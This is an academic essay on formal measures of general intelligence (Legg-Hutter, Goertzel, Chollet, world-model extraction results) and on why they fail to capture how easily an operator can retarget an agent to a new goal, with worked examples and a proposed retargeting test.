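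An agent can also score well while being unable to respond to late changes of goal. Leike and Hutter use a fixed discount and note that an agent can do well just by memorizing what AIXI would do for the first k steps. If it then repeats a single action forever, its score is at most γ^k below AIXI's, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.95 and k = 90, the gap is less than 0.01. From step 91 onwards, AIXI can still adapt, but no reward can change what this agent does, so an operator can't retarget it by changing what is rewarded. The agent is a thought experiment, since even with only two possible percepts per step its lookup table would need about 10²⁷ entries.

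### Obeying a sign for a score of zero

The ties so far involve agents that learn from reward, at least for a while. An agent with a goal input might ignore reward once it is running. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the score uses one of Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines, every agent that ignores reward scores exactly 0, because its score in each environment cancels its score in the mirror version, where every reward has the opposite sign.

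A ten-round game with two rooms shows what this means for retargeting. In each round, a sign shows the name of one room, chosen at random. Entering that room gives a reward of 0.1 in the ordinary version of the game and −0.1 in the mirror version. Entering the other room gives 0 in both versions.

| Agent | Ordinary version | Mirror version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the sign | 1 | −1 | 0 |
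| Always goes left (expected reward) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Always enters the room not named | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys until punished, then enters the other room | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

An agent that knew the version in advance could total 1, so the last agent loses 0.1 by having to find out which version it is in. It has to enter the named room at least once, because the other room gives a reward of 0 in both versions, so entering it doesn't reveal the version.

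The agents rank differently by how easily someone can redirect them using the sign. The obedient agent takes on a new goal in every round from a single bit, without any trials. No sign or reward can redirect the agent that always goes left. Both score 0, and on a symmetric machine they still score 0 when we add up all the other environments.

Agents that learn from reward can also score 0. Alexander and Hutter define an agent's dual as the agent that treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. In the sign game, the dual of the last agent obeys until it receives a reward. It gets 0.1 in the ordinary version and −1 in the mirror version, totaling −0.9. An agent that flips a fair coin to decide whether to act as the last agent or as its dual scores 0 on average. It therefore ties with an agent that always goes left, even though it is an excellent reward learner that pursues the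 opposite of what its operator wants in half of its runs.

Alexander and Hutter discuss using the absolute value of Υ, which would give the dual as much credit as the original. The argument is that answering every question wrong on a true-or-false test takes as much knowledge as answering every question right. An operator who knew that an agent's score was negative could reverse the rewards and get a useful agent. But absolute values don't separate the agents that score 0.

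The same cancellation occurs in the practical test that Legg and Veness built. Its rewards range from −100 to 100, and the first bit of each environment's program determines whether the test flips their signs. To reduce the effect of luck, they ran each program twice, once with each value of that bit. If neither the program nor the agent uses randomness, an agent that follows written instructions and ignores reward gets exactly opposite totals in the two runs.

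The result doesn't hold for the original version of Υ, in which rewards lie between 0 and 1, because without negative rewards an environment has no mirror. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r doesn't help, because an environment that never gives any reward would become one that gives 1 in every round, and its total would exceed the limit of 1. Every agent scores above 0, since some environments give reward regardless of what the agent does. Agents that ignore reward can have different scores.

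We can still construct a similar tie. Suppose the ordinary game gives a reward of 0.1 for choosing the named room and 0 for the other, and a reversed game swaps these rewards. Over both games, the obedient agent gets 1 + 0 = 1, the agent that always goes left expects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the agent that obeys until a round gives no reward gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. But this tie covers only two environments, and it disappears if the machine gives more weight to the ordinary game.

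### Three ways to score an agent with a goal input

The obedient agent had a score because it received its goal as an observation. In general, Υ isn't defined for a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g), because g is an extra input that no environment supplies. To compute a score, we have to fix g, average over it, or include it in the observations.

The choice changes the result. Suppose there are only two environments, both five-cell corridors in which reaching the prize is worth 1 and the agent has one attempt. The prize is at the bottom in the first, which has weight 0.6, and at the top in the second, which has weight 0.4. The agent always goes to the end that g specifies.

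| What happens to g | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed as "bottom" | 0.6 |
| Fixed as "top" | 0.4 |
| Averaged over both goals equally | 0.5 |
| Shown on a sign that is always right | 1 |
| Shown on a sign that is right half the time in each corridor | 0.5 |

Fixing g turns the system into an ordinary agent with one built-in goal, which removes the feature we wanted to measure, its ability to take a goal as input. The score then depends on whether that goal matches what heavily weighted environments reward.

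Averaging over g doesn't restore the feature. By a result Alexander and colleagues proved for mixtures, the average equals the score of an agent that picks a goal at random before it starts, regardless of what the environment rewards, and pursues it for the whole run. Under this rule, a robot that could carry out any instruction perfectly would get credit only when a random instruction happened to match what the environment rewards.

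If g is in the observations, the agent can benefit from its goal input, but its score then depends on how often the signs are right and whether they use words the way the agent does. There are 24 possible codes for matching four words to four destinations. Across all combinations of word and code, an agent that always interprets the words the same way goes to the correct place a quarter of the time, no more often than if it guessed. A real reference machine wouldn't weight the 24 codes equally, but there is no particular reason to expect it to favor the one the agent's designers chose.

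None of these scores is the correct one for a goal-conditioned policy. In the corridor example, the policy, its skills and its retargeting cost stayed the same while its score went from 0.4 to 1.

### What defenders of the score can reply

One reply is that these examples mistake a failure for a skill. Legg and Hutter define the goal by reward, so in the mirror version of the sign game the goal is to stay out of the named room. An agent that walks into it ten times and is punished each time is failing at that goal. On this view, its success in the ordinary version was luck, and a fair measure should cancel that success against its failure in the mirror version.

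This reply is right within Legg and Hutter's framework. If intelligence is the ability to get reward in unknown environments, the obedient agent should score 0. But the reply also implies that Υ doesn't measure how easily someone can give an agent a goal by means other than reward. An operator who controls the sign and wants a delivery in the left-hand room needs to know whether the agent will go where the sign points. The obedient agent will, but the agent that always goes left will do so only when the sign happens to point left. Because the two agents have equal scores, Υ doesn't help the operator choose between them.

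The other reply is that a strong reward learner doesn't need a separate goal input, because it will learn to read instructions wherever that increases its reward. The agent that scored 0.9 did this in a small way, following the sign only while that worked. Υ includes environments with much richer instructions, and an agent that never learns to use them earns less reward there. Legg and Hutter make a similar argument about understanding in reply to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a system that answers questions in Chinese without understanding them. They argue that if understanding affects performance in any well-defined situation, Υ already measures it in part, because Υ covers all such situations.

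This reply works well for agents near the top of the scale and for simple instructions. It is weaker for agents with middling scores, because a quick learner and a slow one can still tie. The reader also needs trials to learn each new code. And instructions in a rich language mostly occur in complicated environments, which have little weight. Suppose a sign names one of 1,024 boxes, and the words are matched to the boxes arbitrarily. There are 1,024! possible matchings, so describing a typical one takes about 8,770 bits. A natural language also pairs many thousands of words with meanings, largely by convention. If an agent couldn't learn any such language, its score would drop by at most the weight of the environments that use one.

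Defenders can respond by choosing a different reference machine. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex machine should closely resemble the real world, so that each challenge is as likely in the test as in reality. If the machine already contained English, environments with English instructions would have short programs, and agents that read English would score higher. Such a machine would be far harder to build than the one Legg and Veness used for their own test, a programming language with eight basic commands plus one they added for random numbers. It would also favor agents that read the language its designers picked, so an agent that followed instructions perfectly in Finnish could still score no better than one that couldn't read.

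## Measures that treat goals separately

In Legg and Hutter's score, an agent can learn its goal only through reward. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a variant, pragmatic general intelligence, in which the agent also receives the goal itself. A goal is a function that takes the history so far and returns a reward. In each round, the agent gets an observation, the current goal, and the reward that this goal assigns.

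As Goertzel restated it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the measure is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(g, μ, T) V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum covers every environment μ, goal g and period of time T, and V is the total reward the agent can expect if it has goal g throughout T. Each environment has weight ν(μ), and each goal has weight γ(g, μ) in that environment. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor γ. The last factor, τ, is 1 if T is a sensible period for judging that goal and 0 otherwise.

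The evaluator chooses the weights γ(g, μ), and can give packing a suitcase for a particular person as much weight as chess. In Υ, that goal gets almost no weight.

Π also gives Shah's two tic-tac-toe players different scores. Suppose the ordinary and reversed rules have equal weight, the player receives the rules as g, and a win or draw earns 1. The minimax player scores 1. The table player scores about ½ against a competent opponent, because it loses the reversed game.

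But the agent still receives reward, so you can't tell from a high score whether it read the goal or worked it out from the reward. Suppose the goal is the number of the box that holds the prize, out of 1,024 boxes. Once the agent finds the right box, it can keep reopening it, and its score is the fraction of openings that hit the prize.

| Openings in T | Reads the number | Ignores the number and searches |
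|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 102,400 | 1 | 0.995 |

If the evaluator judges each goal over a single opening, the difference is easy to see in Π. At 1,024 openings, the searcher scores almost the same as an agent that understands only half the numbers and never finds the other prizes. Over 102,400 openings, the difference almost disappears.

Goertzel's measure of intellectual breadth can distinguish the two tied agents. It uses entropy to measure how evenly an agent's success is spread over environments and goals. If both agents use the same amount of computation, the searcher has a breadth of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and the agent that understands half the numbers has 9. But an agent that reads every number and opens the right box only half the time because of a faulty motor also has a breadth of 10 bits, even though it takes on a new goal immediately and the searcher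 needs hundreds of trials.

### Dividing by computation

Efficient pragmatic general intelligence divides performance by the resources the agent uses:

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(g, μ, T) V(π, μ, g, T) η(Q) / Q

Here η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources on that goal, and the sum now also covers every Q. Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into Q, but doesn't include the length of the goal description or the number of trials.

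This can favor agents that are hard to retarget. Suppose the table player uses one unit of computation per game and the minimax player uses 1,000. With equal weight on the two sets of rules, the table player scores ½ and the minimax player 0.001, even though only the minimax player can adapt. Goertzel also suggests treating each resource as a separate objective and examining the trade-offs. An evaluator could then see that the table player uses less computation and the minimax player is better at new goals.

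### Utility functions instead of reward

Another proposal is to remove the reward channel. The post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests rewriting Υ in terms of utility functions, which rate outcomes without sending the agent a signal. It suggests averaging over utility functions, with more weight on simpler ones, so that the measure can be used without knowing what an agent wants.

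A measure that treats goals separately won't work unless the agent knows which utility function applies. For every function u with values between 0 and 1, there is an opposite function, 1 − u, with a program of nearly the same length. An agent that doesn't know which one applies acts the same way under both, so its results on the two add up to 1. If the two functions in each pair had equal weight, every such agent would score exactly ½. The test therefore has to give the agent u, which makes u a goal input.

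One commenter objected that utility functions apply to states of the world, which an agent usually can't observe completely. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* avoids this problem by defining utility over the history of actions and observations, with AIXI's reward as a special case. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends this approach to a much wider class of functions. Its version of AIXI keeps the usual weighted mixture of environments but maximizes the expected value of u(history), so the environments need not send any reward.

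The function has to be continuous, meaning that the range of utilities still possible shrinks towards zero as the history gets longer. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t in round t. The agent can always do better by waiting one more round, but if it waits forever it gets nothing.

The operator also has to decide how to value a history that stops. Some of AIXI's hypotheses make no predictions after a certain point, and Wyeth and Hutter consider two ways to interpret this. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per round, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first round's reward counts half, the second's a quarter, and so on. If the end means death, always choosing the risky action is worth ⅔ and always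 choosing the safe one is worth 1. If it means only that the hypothesis makes no further predictions, a pessimistic agent assumes the lowest possible reward, 1, in every round from then on. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better choice.

Part of their motivation is that people may want a "modular and user-specifiable utility function" for AI alignment. An operator could replace the utility function u and keep everything the agent has learned about the world. If the prize in the corridor moved to the top, ordinary AIXI would have to discover the change through reward, but this version could head there as soon as it had the new u.

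Wyeth and Hutter define an agent but no score. An evaluator could build a score by giving each agent many different utility functions and averaging the utility it achieves. This would detect whether an agent can be easily retargeted through a goal input, because the agent would have no reward to learn from. For the same reason, it would give an agent no credit for being excellent at inferring goals from reward.

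### Charging for priors and experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. Roughly, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the score. The last three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the fraction the system already has before training. Experience is the fraction it takes in from situations, its own responses and feedback during training. Generalization difficulty is the fraction that remains unexplained by the initial system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. The score averages over tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values them. Chollet recommends tasks that matter to people and rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single absolute scale.

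The formula counts a goal description differently depending on when the system gets it. A description that arrives during training counts as experience, while a goal that the designers built in counts as a prior. After training, the program is fixed, and the formula doesn't count what it encounters in new situations as experience. If those situations include instructions such as "top" or "bottom", following instructions is one task, and each new instruction adds nothing to the count. The ability to read them still counts, as a prior or as experience.

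The formula measures experience in bits, so two agents can have equal measured experience even when one needs far more trials. An agent that reads the box number and one that searches, remembering which boxes were empty, both gain 10 bits, although the search takes an average of 512.5 openings. Chollet notes that evaluators might also want to measure computation, time, energy or risk. He suggests that information efficiency is often a good proxy for energy and risk, but it is a poor one here, especially if opening a box is dangerous.

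A system that can already handle the test situations before training also scores poorly, because the generalization difficulty is low. A robot trained in advance to follow almost any instruction would get little credit for following a new one. This makes sense for Chollet's purpose, since developers could otherwise get a high score by training on enough data. But an operator who buys the robot benefits from being able to change its goal easily, whoever paid for the training.

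Chollet's benchmark, ARC, instead conveys goals through examples. Each puzzle has an average of 3.3 examples, each showing an input grid of colored cells and the correct output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets three attempts and learns only whether each was right. Chollet excluded language because it is acquired knowledge, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a solver can follow a description. The score is the fraction of puzzles solved, which doesn't measure efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, reports that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

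### A test that keeps the reward-only design

When Legg and Veness turned Υ into a practical test, they kept reward as the only official source of information about the goal. In each round, the environment program writes a reward and then an observation. The observation could contain a clue about the goal, but the programs are random strings of commands, so the clue would be in an arbitrary code. Almost 40% of the programs had ten commands or fewer. Once programs reached about 30 commands, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

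The test does measure part of what an operator needs to know, because Legg and Veness reported scores for different episode lengths. An agent gets one reward per round, so these scores show how performance depends on the number of rewards it has observed. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the best agent was MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI. It learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter episodes, while the simpler agents stayed in the same order. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do equally well in short episodes, but their first attempts failed. An operator who changes the goal often might therefore prefer one of the simpler agents, but would choose MC-AIXI if given only the scores from the longest episodes.

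### Using goals to reveal a model of the world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must know to succeed at many different goals. Their agents receive a goal as an input and no reward. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also be a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

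The main assumption in Richens and colleagues' proof is that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent is at least 1 − δ times as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. They proved that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate every transition probability in its world (the chance that a given action leads from one state to another).

Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it 70% of the time, and the door closes again after each push. An examiner gives the agent a goal with two options:

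- Press button A, then push the door 10 times and have it open at most k times.
- Press button B, then push the door 10 times and have it open more than k times.

A good agent presses the button for the option that is more likely to succeed. If k = 6, option A has a 35% chance of success, so the agent presses B. If k = 7, option A has a 62% chance, so it presses A. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65 for the probability that the door opens. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

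The agent never has to push the door, because its choice of button is enough. The examiner can find the switch for 100 pushes in about seven queries by halving the range of possible values of k each time. Shah's table player would fail this kind of test immediately, since its moves don't depend on the goal.

For a true probability p, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

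A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push involves two subgoals and the button adds one. If p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15. At depth 201, or 100 pushes, it is at most 0.05. The bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth. For nearly perfect agents the error falls faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The goals have to involve more than one step. To reach a state on its next move, an agent must know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent can reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it is optimal for every one-step goal.

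A model of the world remains useful when the goal changes. An operator who extracted one from the agent could use it to plan for a new goal without further trials in the world, though the theorem doesn't establish that the agent itself uses its model to plan. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so extracting the model at seven queries per probability would take 14,000 queries.

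### When the agent fails at some goals

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world of that size. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities on average.

| Random steps in training | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
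|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much less after depth 50, presumably because the remaining errors were mostly in what the agents had learned. These agents planned with an explicit model, which the extraction method had no access to. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether other kinds of agents acquire one.

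*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. It describes agents that learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions without an explicit model. A model extracted from their value estimates was accurate enough to train nearly optimal policies for three tasks, and agents that performed better tended to have more accurate models. Extracting the model requires the agent's value estimates as well as its choices.

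The examiner also has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that behavior alone can't determine both an agent's goal and its model. An agent that walks up the corridor may want the prize at the top, or it may want the one at the bottom and be wrong about which way it is going.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices and to worlds they can observe only partly. Randomizing therefore doesn't remove an agent's need to learn how the world works. For agents that randomize, though, the proof requires δ to be below ½ and gives a less accurate estimate.

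A more basic difficulty is that few agents are good at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses actions using only the current state and the goal does worse than δ allows on some goal, possibly a very deep one. Depth can matter because small losses multiply. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to complete each of 500 stages is less than 1% as likely to complete them all.

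Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. For certified transitions, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

In one comparison at n = 100, this bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier one. In a test in a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when its task depended on certified transitions, but wandered and often got stuck in loops when the task depended on uncertified ones.

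The procedure needs an outside estimate of the true probability, for example from a simulator, and certifies a transition only if the agent's choices are consistent with that estimate. This selection partly explains the low errors on certified transitions. An operator could still use the certificates to see which new goals an agent is likely to handle from a description, instead of relying on a single score for all goals.

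### What a test of retargeting would report

A test of retargeting would have to vary two things separately: the number of bits b in the goal description, and the number m of rewards the agent has observed since the goal changed. For each combination, it would report

R(b, m) = V(b, m) / V_best

V(b, m) is the agent's expected reward per episode on the new goal at that point. V_best is the same system's best performance, as in the definition of retargeting cost. The test would average R over a stated set of goals, with weights like Goertzel's γ(g, μ).

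The example of the 1,024 boxes illustrates what the results could look like. The reward indicates only success or failure, while each bit of the description halves the number of boxes that could hold the prize. The table gives the chance that the agent finds the prize in the next box it opens.

| Bits of description | Rewards observed | Agent that only reads | Agent that only learns from reward | Agent that does both |
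|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 31 | 3% | 3% | 100% |

No one could predict the last row from tests of each channel alone. Five bits leave 32 boxes, and an agent that can combine information from both channels needs at most 31 rewards to find the prize. This matters to an operator who can describe a goal only vaguely.

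The evaluator would have to state the language of the descriptions and the kind of reward, since rewards that signal "warmer" or "colder" would shorten the search. The results should also include the computation used at each point. In some trials, the description and the reward should conflict, for example by naming box 7 while the prize is in box 12. An agent that keeps opening box 7 follows its instructions even when they are wrong, which an operator may or may not want.

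If R stays the same no matter how many bits or rewards the agent receives, as it would for Shah's table player, the operator can change the goal only by retraining. The test would then need a separate measure of the resources retraining takes.
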